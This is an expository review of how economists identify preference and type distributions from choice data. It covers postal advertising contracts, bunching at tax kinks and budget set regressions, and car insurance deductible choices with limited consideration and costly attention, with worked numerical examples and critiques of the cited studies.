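In Design 1, the error in types falls by 49% between the smallest and the largest sample, slightly more than the 44% that log(n)/√n implies. Utility is easier to estimate because it comes from adding up Λ over a range of quantities, which averages out some of the errors.

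According to the paper, the error falls as the sample grows, but in Design 2 the error in types rises again at 2,500 customers. A likely reason is that Design 2 breaks one of the paper's conditions. Around 0.5 units, the marginal price under schedule 1 falls faster than marginal value does (by 2.46 per unit against 2, measured in utility). For types between about 0.47 and 0.53, the first-order condition therefore holds at three quantities, and the middle one gives less utility than the other two. Customers who maximised utility would all buy less than about 0.30 or more than about 0.70, so nobody would buy 0.5, where the two distributions are supposed to cross. The simulation finds purchases by solving the first-order condition numerically, so it may have assigned some customers quantities they would never choose.

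For Design 1, the paper also tests Tikhonov regularisation, a standard remedy for ill-posed problems. This version estimates the slope of Λ and penalises large slopes, which introduces bias but keeps noise from building up. With 2,500 customers, its bias is 0.027 and its spread is 0.038, compared with 0.006 and 0.061 for the iterative method. However, the iterative method's "standard deviations" are almost identical to its average maximum errors at all three sample sizes, so the column may be mislabelled. The paper's text reports that the Tikhonov estimator had the smaller mean absolute error, and suggests that it benefits from assuming a smooth Λ.

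Another simulation more closely resembles the postal data. It has three groups of customers with different preferences, and the analyst must also estimate the price schedules. With 500 customers per sample, or roughly 125 to 210 per group, the largest error in the estimated distribution of types averages 16 to 24 percentage points, depending on the group. With 2,500 customers per sample, it averages 7 to 11 points.

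### Advertising mail in 2009 and 2012

The real data come from a European mail carrier that delivers unaddressed advertising, leaflets that go to every household in an area. Centorrino and colleagues drop small sectors and sectors with extreme quantities, which leaves 15,341 contracts from 2009 and 17,875 from 2012. They report results for four sectors.

| Sector | Contracts, 2009 | Contracts, 2012 | Average items, 2009 | Average items, 2012 |
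|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown services | 84 | 323 | 176,000 | 303,000 |
| Car dealers | 621 | 363 | 108,000 | 142,000 |
| Electronics shops | 169 | 393 | 115,000 | 189,000 |
| Health aids | 453 | 454 | 194,000 | 284,000 |

The paper also lists average prices, which it describes as pence per item. For breakdown services they rise from 7.39 to 11.82, a 60% increase, while average volume rose 72%. In all four sectors the prices are close to proportional to the volumes, so they look more like total prices in thousands of pounds. If so, breakdown services paid about 4.2 pence per item in 2009 and 3.9 in 2012.

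Each business negotiated its price and quantity with the carrier, so no posted tariff was available. Centorrino and colleagues therefore model the total price as a schedule common to all businesses that year plus a per-item amount specific to each business, which may reflect its bargaining power. Businesses that send more may also bargain better, so fitting prices directly to quantities would give a misleading schedule. The researchers instead use differences between sectors as an instrument, assuming that a business's sector affects how much mail it wants but not, on average, how good a deal it gets. This assumption would fail if, say, national breakdown companies bargained harder than local car dealers.

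The price schedule follows a formula with a few parameters to estimate, so the analysis assumes a functional form for prices even though the method avoids one for utility. The paper prints neither the formula nor the fitted schedules, so readers can't check whether the two marginal prices are equal at a quantity of zero, as the theorem requires.

The main finding is that low-volume buyers are more price-sensitive than high-volume buyers in all four sectors, as measured by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. Centorrino and colleagues suggest this is because large advertisers have no other way to reach so many households, while small ones can switch to other media.

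Part of this pattern comes from the model's assumption that a higher type adds the same amount to the value of every unit. If marginal value falls in a straight line and the price per item is flat, a price rise makes every business cut the same number of items. A cut of 1,000 items is 2% of a mailing of 50,000 but 0.2% of one of 500,000. The estimated curve doesn't have to be straight, so the data could have offset this effect. But a model in which types multiply the value of the good can fit two samples almost as well, and it might give a different pattern. The paper also counts a contract covering several areas as several contracts, so some "low-volume buyers" may be large businesses with a small mailing in one area.

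The paper finds the same pattern when it raises the whole price schedule to a power instead of scaling it up. This adds little, because the second elasticity is just the first multiplied by 1 + ln P. The multiplier also depends on the unit of money. For a £5,000 contract, it is 2.6 if P is in thousands of pounds and 9.5 if P is in pounds.

### Did tastes stay the same?

The method attributes the whole difference between the 2009 and 2012 purchases to the price schedules. But 2009 was a recession year, and the mix of customers had changed a lot by 2012. The number of breakdown contracts nearly quadrupled, while the number of car dealers' contracts fell by 42%. In the Insee case, D'Haultfœuille and Février could use a change in the bonus that came from outside the model, but the postal application has no comparable event.

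In *Estimation of demand for unaddressed mail in the UK*, Fève, Florens and colleagues (2018) estimated how demand for the same product responds to price. They used Royal Mail contracts from the same period, probably the same data, since Fève and Florens worked on both studies. Their long-run elasticities range from −0.6 to −1.5. Even at −1.5, a 7% fall in price per item would raise volume by only about 11%, far short of the 72% rise in the average breakdown contract. The comparison is rough, because larger orders also earn discounts, but it suggests that something besides the price schedule changed.

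Feve and colleagues found that adding macroeconomic variables improved their estimates. The two-schedule analysis includes no such variables. They also describe a tariff with one price across all five delivery zones for mailings under 25,000 items and different prices by zone for larger mailings. This tariff is hard to represent as one smooth schedule. In their linear models, the price effects were no longer statistically significant once they allowed for negotiated prices or for differences between zones. They doubted that such a wide range of elasticities could guide pricing decisions on its own.

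A third price schedule would allow a real test of the method's assumptions. Two samples supply two equations for two unknown functions, so the method can nearly always find a Λ and a u that fit, though it would fail if, for example, the estimated types fell as rank rose. With three schedules, an analyst could estimate both functions from two and predict purchases under the third. A wrong prediction would show that tastes had shifted or that some other assumption was false. The postal data also cover 2010 and 2011, which the paper leaves out, so this test may already be possible if the tariff differed in those years.

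*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) gives a broader test that doesn't require types to be a single number. It checks whether purchases under several budgets could come from one stable distribution of utility functions of any shape. Even if the data passed, we would not know the distribution, because many distributions would produce the same purchases.

Even a test with several prices can miss a faulty model. In *Stress Testing Structural Models of Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Bodoh-Creed, Hickman and colleagues (2023) used ride-hailing data in which the company assigned discounts at random. Their basic model, like the postal one, has one-dimensional types, so customers keep their rank in demand when the price changes. Comparing several discounts within one experiment gave no reason to reject the model, but combining two experiments did. They attribute the difference to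 customers who also use a rival service, whom the two experiments selected differently. These customers take extra rides when they get a discount, so they can overtake loyal customers in the ranking. Bodoh-Creed and colleagues estimate that about 16% of customers did not keep their rank.

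## Income tax: what many budget sets reveal and what kinks do not

The postal study had only two price schedules. Income tax provides many more menus, because governments change rates and thresholds over time and local rates differ. Tax schedules also have the sharp thresholds that the two-schedule theorem excludes. Some economists have tried to use those thresholds to measure how strongly people respond to tax.

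### Tax brackets and the isoelastic model

Most tax systems apply a constant rate within each bracket, so after-tax income A(y) consists of straight segments that meet at kinks. Each segment has a slope ρ, which is the share of an extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps (the net-of-tax rate). It also has an intercept R, the "virtual income" where the segment would meet zero earnings if extended back. Suppose the tax is zero up to $20,000 and 16% on anything above that. The first segment has slope 1 and intercept 0, and the second has slope 0.84 and intercept $3,200. Someone who earns $30,000 keeps 0.84 × 30,000 + 3,200 = $28,400.

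Studies of bunching usually assume an isoelastic utility function, in which a person of type η who earns y gets utility

A(y) − [η/(1 + 1/e)] × (y/η)^(1 + 1/e)

The first term is consumption and the second is the cost of the effort needed to earn y. On a straight budget line with slope ρ, the best choice is

y = ηρ^e

So η is what the person would earn without tax. The number e is the elasticity of taxable income, which means that people earn about e% more when the share they keep rises by 1%. In the basic version e is the same for everyone, so a single number replaces the shared function u of the postal model. Governments need e to predict how much revenue a tax change will raise.

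### Reading the elasticity from a kink

In this model, people bunch at the $20,000 threshold. With an elasticity of 0.4, someone of type $20,500 would earn $20,500 if they kept every dollar, but only about $19,100 if they kept 84 cents of every dollar, so they stop at exactly $20,000. Saez (2010) proposed estimating the elasticity, e, from the size of this group. If 2% of taxpayers are at the threshold, and about 1.4% would otherwise have earned within each $1,000 above it, then the group must include everyone who would have earned up to about $21,400, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.4.

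The weak point is the figure of 1.4%. Nobody can observe how many people would have earned $20,500 without the tax, because those people are now at the threshold with everyone else. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, show that this gap defeats the method unless the analyst assumes something about types. Let K be the income at the kink, ρ₁ and ρ₂ the slopes below and above it, and F the distribution of types. The share of people at the kink is

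P = F(Kρ₂^(−e)) − F(Kρ₁^(−e))

This is one equation with two unknowns, the number e and the function F. A large P may mean that people respond strongly to tax, or that many people have types in the range that ends up at the kink. For a kink at $20,000 with 2% of taxpayers on it, each of these accounts fits:

| Elasticity | Types who stop at the kink | Average density of types needed |
|---|---|---|
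| 0.2 | $20,000 to $20,710 | 2.8% per $1,000 |
| 0.4 | $20,000 to $21,445 | 1.4% per $1,000 |
| 0.8 | $20,000 to $22,994 | 0.7% per $1,000 |

The incomes of people away from the kink don't help identify the elasticity, e. Once the analyst has chosen e, each of those incomes corresponds to exactly one type, so any choice of e fits them perfectly. The paper proves that for every positive e, some smooth distribution of types reproduces the whole distribution of income. A group at the kink does show that e is above zero, since people who ignored tax would have no reason to gather there.

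Saez gets a single answer by assuming that the density of types is linear across the gap. Chetty and colleagues (2011) instead fit a polynomial to incomes on both sides and extend it through the gap. Defenders of these methods argue that any smooth density is nearly linear over a small enough interval. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this argument is circular, because the width of the interval depends on e.

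Some elasticities are more believable than others. If the density is about 1.4% per $1,000 on either side of the gap, an elasticity of 0.2 requires the density to double within a $710 range that happens to start at the tax threshold, which most people would find odd. But this is a judgment about how types are distributed, which the analyst has to add to the data.

### What the kink probability measures in general

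The same difficulty arises without the isoelastic formula and with people who differ in any number of ways. Imagine a straight budget line that passes through the kink with a slope ρ between ρ₂ and ρ₁. Let g(ρ) be the density of people at income K on that line, and let e(ρ) be the average elasticity of the people who would choose K. (This is a compensated elasticity, which leaves out the effect of simply being richer or poorer.) Then

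P = ∫ (K/ρ) g(ρ) e(ρ) dρ, with ρ running from ρ₂ to ρ₁

The share of people at the kink equals responsiveness times density, added up over all the slopes that the kink skips. Nobody faces those slopes, so g could be any positive function between the two ends. The average elasticity of the people at the kink, weighted by (K/ρ)g(ρ), could therefore be any positive number. This average also covers only people who would choose an income of K, and others may respond differently.

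An extra assumption narrows the range. The density of incomes just below the kink gives g(ρ₁), and the density just above gives g(ρ₂). If g only rises or only falls in between, it stays between these two values, and the average elasticity ē satisfies

P/[K ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) × larger density] ≤ ē ≤ P/[K ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) × smaller density]

With 2% of people at the kink and densities of 1.2% and 1.6% per $1,000 on its two sides, the elasticity is between 0.36 and 0.48. If the density peaks at the kink, the true value could be lower than 0.36.

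Bounds from real data are wider, partly because people rarely land exactly on a threshold. They cluster near it, so analysts use only the total number of people in a window around the kink. Blomquist and colleagues apply this method to the tax returns of married American couples from the 1960s, which Saez used for one of his estimates. The tax rate at the first threshold rose from zero to 16% on average. Blomquist and colleagues assume that everyone has the same elasticity and that the density of types inside the window stays between its values at the two edges.

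| Window around the kink | Saez's method | Polynomial method | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±$1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
| ±$2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 to 0.385 |
| ±$3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 to 0.908 |
| ±$4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 to 1.516 |

The two point estimates more than double as the window grows, and analysts usually choose the window by looking at a graph. A lower bound of zero means that the number of people in the window is compatible with no response to tax. The density of incomes rises steeply in this part of the distribution, so people who did not respond to the tax could account for the whole count. In the narrowest window, the polynomial estimate exceeds the upper bound, which can happen because the two methods estimate the densities at the window's edges differently.

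Notches, where the tax bill itself jumps, have the same weakness, because the number of people just below a notch doesn't determine the elasticity. Under isoelastic utility, the empty range of incomes just above the notch would determine it, but real data rarely have such a gap.

### Why two distributions succeed where many kinks fail

Adding more kinks does not identify the elasticity, because a finite number of kinks gives only a finite number of facts about F, which is a whole function. Suppose the rate above $20,000 rises from 16% to 20%, and the share of people at the threshold grows from 2% to 2.6%. For any elasticity, an analyst can place 2% of types in the range that stopped at the old kink and another 0.6% in the extra range that stops only at the new one. The second kink therefore adds an unknown along with an equation. Blomquist and colleagues conclude in their 2023 review that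 variation in kinks can at most narrow the range of possible elasticities.

Two complete distributions of income contain far more. Suppose the same population faces a flat tax of 30% and later one of 20%, and median income rises from $40,000 to $42,000. In the isoelastic model the median person has the same type both times, so

e = ln(42,000/40,000) / ln(0.80/0.70) ≈ 0.37

The median type is then about $45,600, and the same formula gives the type at every other rank. We can also check the model against the data, because it implies that income rose by 5% at every rank. With tax brackets, the comparison works for people on the straight segments. In an early version of the bunching paper, Blomquist and Newey state the key condition that the tax rate at the chosen income must differ between the two budget sets for at least one person. The distribution of types must also stay the same, as in the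 postal model.

The isoelastic formula leaves only one unknown number besides F, so two distributions are more than enough. The two-schedule theorem recovers a whole utility function as well as F, which requires both distributions in full and the postal model's restrictions on types.

### Predicting a reform without recovering types

A finance ministry that wants to predict average income under a new tax schedule may not need to identify types. It can instead estimate how average income varies with the budget set people face, a relationship economists call the budget set regression. This is difficult because a schedule with J segments takes 2J + 1 numbers to describe: J itself, plus a slope and an intercept for each segment. A schedule with four brackets takes nine numbers, and even a large sample is sparse in nine dimensions.

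Utility maximisation removes most of these dimensions. Suppose marginal tax rates rise with income, which makes the budget set convex, and each person has a single best point on any straight budget line. Whether a person earns more than y then depends only on the budget segment at y. If a little more work isn't worth it there, it won't be worth it further up, where they keep less of each extra dollar. The share of people who earn y or less therefore depends only on y and that segment's slope ρ and intercept R, however many brackets there are. It equals G(y | ρ, R), the share who would earn y or less on a straight budget line with that slope and intercept.

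Average income follows from G. With one kink, it is

average income = m₂ − s₁ + s₂

where m₂ is average income if everyone faced the second segment extended in both directions, and s₁ and s₂ are the average shortfalls below the kink on the first and second extended lines. (People above the kink count as a shortfall of zero.) Take the 16% tax above $20,000, an elasticity of 0.4, and three people of types $15,000, $21,000 and $30,000. On the extended second line they would earn about $13,990, $19,585 and $27,979, so m₂ is $20,518 and s₂ is $2,142. On the first line only the lowest type falls short, which makes s₁ $1,667. The formula gives $20,993. Under the actual tax the three earn $15,000, $20,000 and $27,979, and their average is the same. Each further kink adds another pair of shortfalls.

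The calculation uses only distributions of income on straight lines. It doesn't require e or any individual's type, although the types helped to construct this example. In practice, the analyst approximates G by a mixture of fixed distributions whose weights depend on slope and intercept, and can then estimate everything by linear regression. Blomquist, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear Budget Set Regressions for the Random Utility Model*, also find that a slightly nonconvex budget set does little harm if the nonconvexity occurs at low incomes that few people choose.

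Working with averages also allows for errors. People may miss the income they are aiming for, or misreport it, and the regression is still correct if these errors average zero for every target income and budget set. The two-schedule method is not robust to such errors, which would also explain why many datasets show nobody exactly at a kink. Blomquist and colleagues cite simulations of a standard labour supply model that ignores errors in recorded hours. With the larger of two error sizes, the model overestimated the effect of a hypothetical tax reform by 140%.

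This approach limits which questions we can answer. It can predict the effects of reforms within the range of budget sets already in the data, but it usually can't predict how people would respond to a single flat tax if nobody has faced one.

### The Swedish reform

Between 1980 and 1991 Sweden cut its marginal tax rates. Blomquist and Newey (2002), in *Nonparametric Estimation with Nonlinear Budget Sets*, used the budget set regression to estimate the effect on labour supply. In one of their richer specifications, they estimated that the reform raised average hours by 3.31%, with a standard error of 0.795. A conventional model, which assumes formulas for both preferences and their distribution, gave 5.46%. If the conventional model were right, the standard error of the difference could be no larger than 0.795, so the gap of 2.15 percentage points would be at least 2.7 standard errors and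 unlikely to be due to chance.

*Tax Reform Evaluation Using Nonparametric Methods* (Blomquist, Eklof and Newey, 2001), a companion study of the same reform, found that the estimated responses from the conventional model were almost twice as large as the nonparametric ones. It also found that higher indirect taxes and redesigned transfers almost cancelled the gain in hours worked from lower marginal rates.

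The 2002 estimates relied on the assumption that people differ in a single number. Later work proved that the same formula holds however many ways people differ, so the estimates do not need that assumption.

For taxable income, as opposed to hours, the analyst must separate the effect of tax from growth in productivity. Blomquist and colleagues, who study Swedish earnings from 1993 to 2008, assume that productivity grows at a constant rate and that tastes don't change once earnings are adjusted for it. A rate of 1.4% a year fits best and is close to estimates from other data. They find that raising the slopes of all segments increases average income with an elasticity of 0.52. This elasticity describes a change to an entire tax schedule, so it isn't directly comparable with the e in Saez's formula.

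### Budget sets that depend on choices

All these comparisons assume that people with different budget sets have, on average, the same tastes. This may not hold. A spouse's earnings shift a person's budget set upwards, and hard-working people may marry each other. In a naive regression, extra household income would then appear to make people work more. People who care about high earnings may also move to places with low taxes.

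One remedy is to use a control variable, a measured quantity for which tastes are unrelated to budget sets among people with the same value. The analyst estimates average income for each combination of budget set and control variable, then, for each budget set, averages those estimates over the control variable's population distribution. This requires every value of the control variable to occur with every budget set, which is a strong condition.

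To handle spouses' income, the Swedish work first predicts a household's non-labour income from the benefits it would receive if the spouse earned nothing, then uses the unexplained part as the control variable. The regression also includes an indicator for each locality. The problem is harder in American data, because owning a home changes a household's budget set considerably and homeowners may differ from others in their attitude to work. Blomquist and colleagues know of no control variable for the choice to own a home. In Sweden, that choice affects only the lowest segment of the budget set and matters little.

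### Whether one number per person is enough

There is good evidence that people respond to tax to different degrees. Kumar and Liang (2020), whose study Blomquist and colleagues describe, used an American panel of tax returns from 1979 to 1990 and allowed each taxpayer a different elasticity. A person's tax rate depends on how much they choose to earn, so Kumar and Liang used changes in the net-of-tax rate at fixed income levels as instruments. Each instrument gives an average elasticity, with most weight on the people whose rates that change affected. These averages ranged from 0.28 to 1.48, and using all the changes together gave 0.57. The method assigns everyone the tax rate at their chosen income, which is wrong for people at or near kinks, and Blomquist and colleagues know of no check on how much this matters.

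These figures are evidence against a single elasticity for everyone. They don't show that a type must be more than one number, since responsiveness might rise or fall with a one-dimensional type. Cross-sectional data on choices between two goods, such as consumption and leisure, can't establish whether one number is enough.

The reason starts with a condition that utility maximisation places on G:

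∂G/∂ρ − y × ∂G/∂R ≤ 0

The left-hand side is the effect of making a budget line slightly steeper while pivoting it around the income y. Incomes above y now leave people with more to spend, and incomes below y leave them with less. Nobody who earned more than y has a reason to drop to y or below, so the share earning y or less can't rise. This restriction extends the Slutsky condition, a standard test of whether one consumer's demand is rational, to distributions. Blomquist and colleagues find that their regression on the Swedish earnings data satisfies the restrictions of utility maximisation at the choices in over 95% of observations.

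Conversely, if G is smooth and satisfies the condition, some population of utility maximisers would produce exactly that G, and one-dimensional types are always enough. The incomes at a given rank, say the 30th percentile, on every straight budget line pass the test of rationality when treated as one imaginary person's choices. A population with one such person for each rank has the same income distribution as the real one on every straight budget line. Blomquist and colleagues credit the result essentially to Hausman and Newey (2016). *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* cites an equivalent finding by Hoderlein and Stoye (2015).

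Two workers are enough to illustrate it. Ann responds strongly to tax and Ben hardly at all.

| | Income when keeping 50 cents per dollar | Income when keeping 80 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Ben | $40,000 | $42,000 |

An observer with repeated cross-sections can't match a worker's income at one tax rate to the same worker's income at another. The data contain incomes of $30,000 and $40,000 at the first rate, and $42,000 and $50,000 at the second. A one-dimensional account fits them perfectly: a low type goes from $30,000 to $42,000 and a high type from $40,000 to $50,000. In truth, one worker goes from $30,000 to $50,000 and the other from $40,000 to $42,000. Average income rises by $11,000 either way, so using the wrong account doesn't affect a forecast of the average. But it does hide that one worker responds about ten times as much as the other in dollars,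 because it has the two responding almost equally.

More tax rates wouldn't show whether people change places in the ranking, because the observer could always label the lower earner at each rate the low type. Convex tax schedules wouldn't show it either, since the incomes people choose on them depend only on G. For the same reason, a third price schedule with convex budget sets couldn't show it, though it could refute a particular formula, such as the postal model's additive types. A recovered distribution of types therefore rests on an assumption that these data cannot test. This argument doesn't directly cover volume discounts, which make the postal budget set nonconvex.

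With three or more goods, a one-dimensional type does restrict the data. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* tests for rational choice without assuming a one-dimensional type, using British household spending on five groups of goods. The estimated demands violated the conditions for rational choice slightly, but the violation wasn't statistically significant.

### Who gains from a change in the budget

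The choice between these accounts affects welfare estimates. Suppose Ann and Ben each have isoelastic utility, with implied elasticities of 1.09 for Ann and 0.10 for Ben. Letting them keep 80 cents of each dollar instead of 50 is then worth about $12,000 to Ann and $12,300 to Ben. In the one-dimensional account, the gains are $11,500 for the low type and $12,800 for the high type. The total is the same, but the one-dimensional account overstates how much the reform favours high earners.

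In this example, being richer doesn't change how much anyone works. When income does affect choices, even the average gain is uncertain, and Hausman and Newey derive bounds for it. Bhattacharya and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to smooth budget sets, such as the trade-off between rent and school quality. They note that the distribution of gains is also generally not identified when there are no limits on how people can differ.

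Part of Bhattacharya and colleagues' theory needs no restriction on types. If the rent schedule changes slightly, the compensation a family needs equals the change in rent at the school quality it has chosen. They also prove a symmetry condition, so when several features of the schedule change, the total compensation doesn't depend on the order of the changes. But adding up compensation over a large reform requires knowing how each family's choice changes along the way, which cross-sections don't show. They therefore assume that types are one-dimensional and that families keep the same rank in demand for school quality under every schedule. The same assumption applied to Ann and Ben would give gains of $11,500 and $12,800.

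## Insurance and product menus: people who differ in more than one way

Ann and Ben differed both in what they would earn without tax and in how strongly they responded to it, and the tax data could not show this. Insurance customers can differ in more basic ways. One dreads large losses, another overestimates how often cars get stolen, and a third has never looked at most of the policies on offer. Barseghyan and Molinari (2023) prove in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* that car insurance choices can be used to tell the first two kinds of people apart, even when some customers overlook options.

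### Two reasons to buy insurance

Their data come from a US insurer whose customers choose deductibles, the amounts they must pay toward a claim. They choose one deductible for collision cover and another for comprehensive cover, which pays for theft, fire, flood and similar losses. Five collision deductibles and six comprehensive ones give 30 possible bundles.

Cutting the collision deductible from $500 to $250 costs $56 on average. A typical household has an 8.1% chance of a claim, so the lower deductible saves it about $20 on average. About a quarter of households still chose a collision deductible of $250 or less.

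Two theories explain why people pay more than the average saving. Under expected utility theory, they use the correct probabilities but large losses hurt disproportionately. A household with risk aversion ν would pay (1/ν) ln(1 − μ + μe^(νd)) to avoid losing d dollars with probability μ. Under Yaari's dual theory, people count dollars at face value but distort probabilities. Barseghyan and Molinari use the distortion

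Ω(μ) = exp(−(−ln μ)^ω)

and the household would pay Ω(μ) × d. If ω is 1, there is no distortion. If ω is 0.7, a 10% risk counts as a 17% risk.

Each household follows one of two theories. Households that follow expected utility differ in ν, and the rest differ in ω. The observer wants to know the share α of households that follow expected utility, and the distribution of ν or ω within each group.

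One line of insurance may not distinguish the two groups. Suppose the chance of a claim is 8% for collision and 2% for comprehensive, and each line offers deductibles of $1,000 and $500. The table gives the most that each of two households would pay for the lower deductible.

| Household | Collision | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, ν = 0.0005 | $56 | $14 |
| Dual theory, ω = 0.843 | $56 | $21 |

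The two households make the same collision choices at any price. But the second household exaggerates rare events more than common ones, so it values comprehensive cover more than the first does.

### Which price changes separate the groups

The insurer calculates a base price for each household in each line, then multiplies it by fixed factors to price the deductibles. Within a line, lower deductibles therefore all become more or less expensive together. The useful variation is between lines, because some households face a high collision price and a low comprehensive price, and others face the reverse.

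Suppose that the lower deductible costs $56 extra for collision and $18 extra for comprehensive, and that everyone considers every option. An expected-utility household that is undecided about collision would pay only $14 for the comprehensive cut, so collision decides whether households in this group leave the cheapest bundle. In the dual-theory group, a household that would pay exactly $18 for the comprehensive cut would pay only $52 for the collision cut, so comprehensive decides. The share of households that choose the cheapest bundle is therefore

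α × F(collision cutoff) + (1 − α) × G(comprehensive cutoff)

where F and G are the shares of each group below the cutoff at which its members leave.

If the collision price rises slightly, only the first term changes. The number of households that switch to the cheapest bundle shows how many expected-utility households are near that level of risk aversion. A small change in the comprehensive price gives the corresponding number for the other group. By repeating this at other price pairs, the observer traces out α times the density of ν. Because the density integrates to one, the area under this curve is α.

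Prices need to vary only near the price pairs that leave some household undecided in both lines of insurance. The method can therefore work even though the two base prices have a correlation of 0.74. If prices cover only part of the range of ν, the observer learns the shape of the density in that part but not the share α.

Each household's attitude to risk must be the same in both lines of insurance, and it must be unrelated to prices among households with the same claim probabilities. The second condition would fail if, for example, the insurer charged older drivers less and older drivers were more risk-averse. Barseghyan and Molinari also note that a dual-theory household behaves exactly like one with mistaken beliefs about its chance of a claim. One therefore can't tell from the share α whether the other households have different tastes or are wrong about the odds.

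### When an overlooked option looks unwanted

Limited consideration means that people choose the best of the options they have looked at, which may not be the best on the menu. It can easily pass for a taste. Suppose a lower deductible saves $25 on average, and compare two populations:

- In the first, everyone compares both policies. For 60% of people the lower deductible is worth $60, and the other 40% don't mind risk, so for them it is worth $25.
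- In the second, it is worth $60 to everyone, but 40% never look beyond the cheapest policy.

At any price between $25 and $60, 60% of each population buys the lower deductible. The two populations would buy at different rates if the price were below $25, but an insurer that charged so little would lose money on claims. An observer who assumed that everyone compares policies would conclude that 40% of the second population don't mind risk. At a price of $40, showing everyone both policies would make 40% of the second population better off by $20 each and change nothing in the first.

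The insurer's data contain choices that neither theory can explain. About 13% of households chose a $200 collision deductible. At the company's prices, virtually nobody should, because households less worried about risk should prefer $250 and more worried ones should prefer $100. A household might still pick $200 if it has looked at only some of the bundles.

Barseghyan and Molinari's theorem allows each household to consider a random set of bundles. The set may depend on which theory the household follows, but not on prices or on the household's degree of risk aversion or distortion. A higher collision price then moves households between the cheapest bundle and many others, depending on which bundles they consider. The proof focuses on price pairs that would leave a household with a given ν indifferent in both lines of insurance. As prices cross such a point, the order in which bundles become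 attractive to that household changes, so the response of the cheapest bundle's share jumps. All other responses change smoothly. After a calculable adjustment, the jump is proportional to the density at that ν.

To recover α as well, the observer must assume that both groups are equally likely to notice certain combinations of bundles. The theorem also requires a continuous density of risk aversion, which rules out the first population in the example because a positive share of that population is risk neutral.

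### What the insurance data show

The sample has 7,736 households that first bought their policies between 2003 and 2007. To estimate the model, Barseghyan and Molinari assume specific formulas for the two distributions. They also assume that households always consider the cheapest bundle, and that each of the other bundles has its own probability of being considered, which is the same for both groups. A 10% chance of losing $500 has an expected loss of $50, and the table shows how much more than $50 the average household in each group would pay to avoid that risk.

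| Assumption | Share following expected utility | Expected-utility group | Dual-theory group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited consideration | 46% | $111 | $58 |
| Everyone considers everything | 20% | $195 | $43 |

Ignoring limited consideration more than halves the estimated share of expected-utility households and makes them look far more afraid of risk.

The limited-consideration model reproduces the shares of the 30 bundles almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for the model because it has 29 free consideration probabilities to fit 29 independent shares. A stricter test would be to recover the densities again from purchases of the most expensive bundle and compare the two results. Barseghyan and Molinari describe this possibility, but only 0.7% of the sample, about 54 households, bought that bundle.

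They estimate that households would gain $30 each on average if they considered every bundle. The gain falls to $18 if dual-theory households' policies are valued at the true probabilities. The right figure depends on whether these households' distortion of probabilities is a preference or a mistake, which can't be determined from their choices.

Predicting the effect of a new menu is also hard. If the insurer merged the two lines into one product, the average household could lose $3 or gain $52, depending on how many of the new options people looked at, which can't be inferred from their old choices.

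### When attention is costly

Prices may affect what people look at. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study people who decide how much to find out before choosing. Each person knows part of an option's payoff, such as its price, and has prior beliefs about the rest. More information costs λ per unit. The probability of choosing option j is then

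P̄ⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ) / Σₖ P̄ₖ exp(vₖ/λ)

where vⱼ is the option's actual payoff and P̄ⱼ is the person's average probability of choosing j across all the payoffs they think possible. Suppose someone chooses A over B 73% of the time. Perhaps A is better by an amount equal to λ and the person had no initial leaning. Or perhaps the two are equally good and the person leaned towards A from the start, with P̄ at 73%.

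Costly attention can also produce limited consideration. Suppose the uncertain part of an option's payoff is equally likely to be +$100 or −$100, and the alternative is worth zero. If the attention cost parameter λ is $100, a person investigates the option only when the known part of its payoff is between −$43 and $43. If λ is $200, the range shrinks to between −$24 and $24. Outside the range, the person accepts or rejects the option without investigating. A price cut can therefore change whether someone investigates an option, a possibility that Barseghyan and Molinari's assumptions exclude.

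Suppose first that people have no unobserved differences. The observer can compare two situations with the same known payoffs where the uncertain payoff turns out differently. The initial leaning cancels out, and λ equals the change in payoff divided by the change in the log odds of choosing the option. With at least three options and some features specific to each, the observer can identify both the cost of information and the part of the payoff that people must investigate, up to location and scale. This holds even if people's prior beliefs are wrong and the observer doesn't know them.

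The part of the payoff people already know is harder to identify, because it affects both the value of an option and the decision to investigate. The observer can identify it if they know people's prior beliefs, and otherwise only by restricting its form. Once the observer has all these components, they can identify the prior beliefs from choices too.

Unobserved differences between people weaken these results. The payoffs that people must investigate are still identified, but to identify how the cost of information varies, the analyst must already know part of the cost function. To identify the payoffs people already know, Kristensen and Zhu must assume that people's prior beliefs are at least close to the truth, or that the analyst partly knows those beliefs.

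They find no way to recover the prior beliefs, though they don't prove it impossible. The observed choices mix the effects of two unknown distributions, one describing what people expected and the other how they differ. Throughout, the observer must also know which features people knew in advance and which they had to investigate.

### Products with several features

A phone customer may care a lot about calls and little about texts, so one number can't describe their type. Aryal studies a seller who offers bundles of several features to customers with a separate taste for each. A customer with tastes θ₁ and θ₂ gets utility

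θ₁v₁(q₁) + θ₂v₂(q₂) − P(q₁, q₂)

from q₁ minutes of calls and q₂ texts. If utility is linear, so that v₁(q₁) = q₁ and v₂(q₂) = q₂, one market is enough for customers whose type gets its own bundle. As in the postal model, the value of another unit equals its marginal price, so the slopes of the price schedule at the chosen bundle are the customer's two tastes.

When customers differ in several tastes, the seller generally earns more by selling the same bundle to some different types. Aryal calls the customers who share a bundle medium types. To recover their tastes, he uses observed traits that affect how much people value each feature but are unrelated to their unobserved tastes. He needs at least as many of these traits as the product has features. He also assumes that the seller chose the most profitable menu, which helps him determine which customers share a bundle.

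If utility is nonlinear, the marginal price of a minute equals θ₁ × v₁′(q₁), and data from one market identify only this product. A heavy caller may have a strong taste for calls, or the value of extra minutes may fall slowly for everyone. A second market with different marginal prices can separate the two explanations. Suppose the median caller uses 100 minutes at a marginal price of 10 cents in one market and 150 minutes at 6 cents in the other. If the two median callers have the same taste, v₁′(150) is 60% of v₁′(100).

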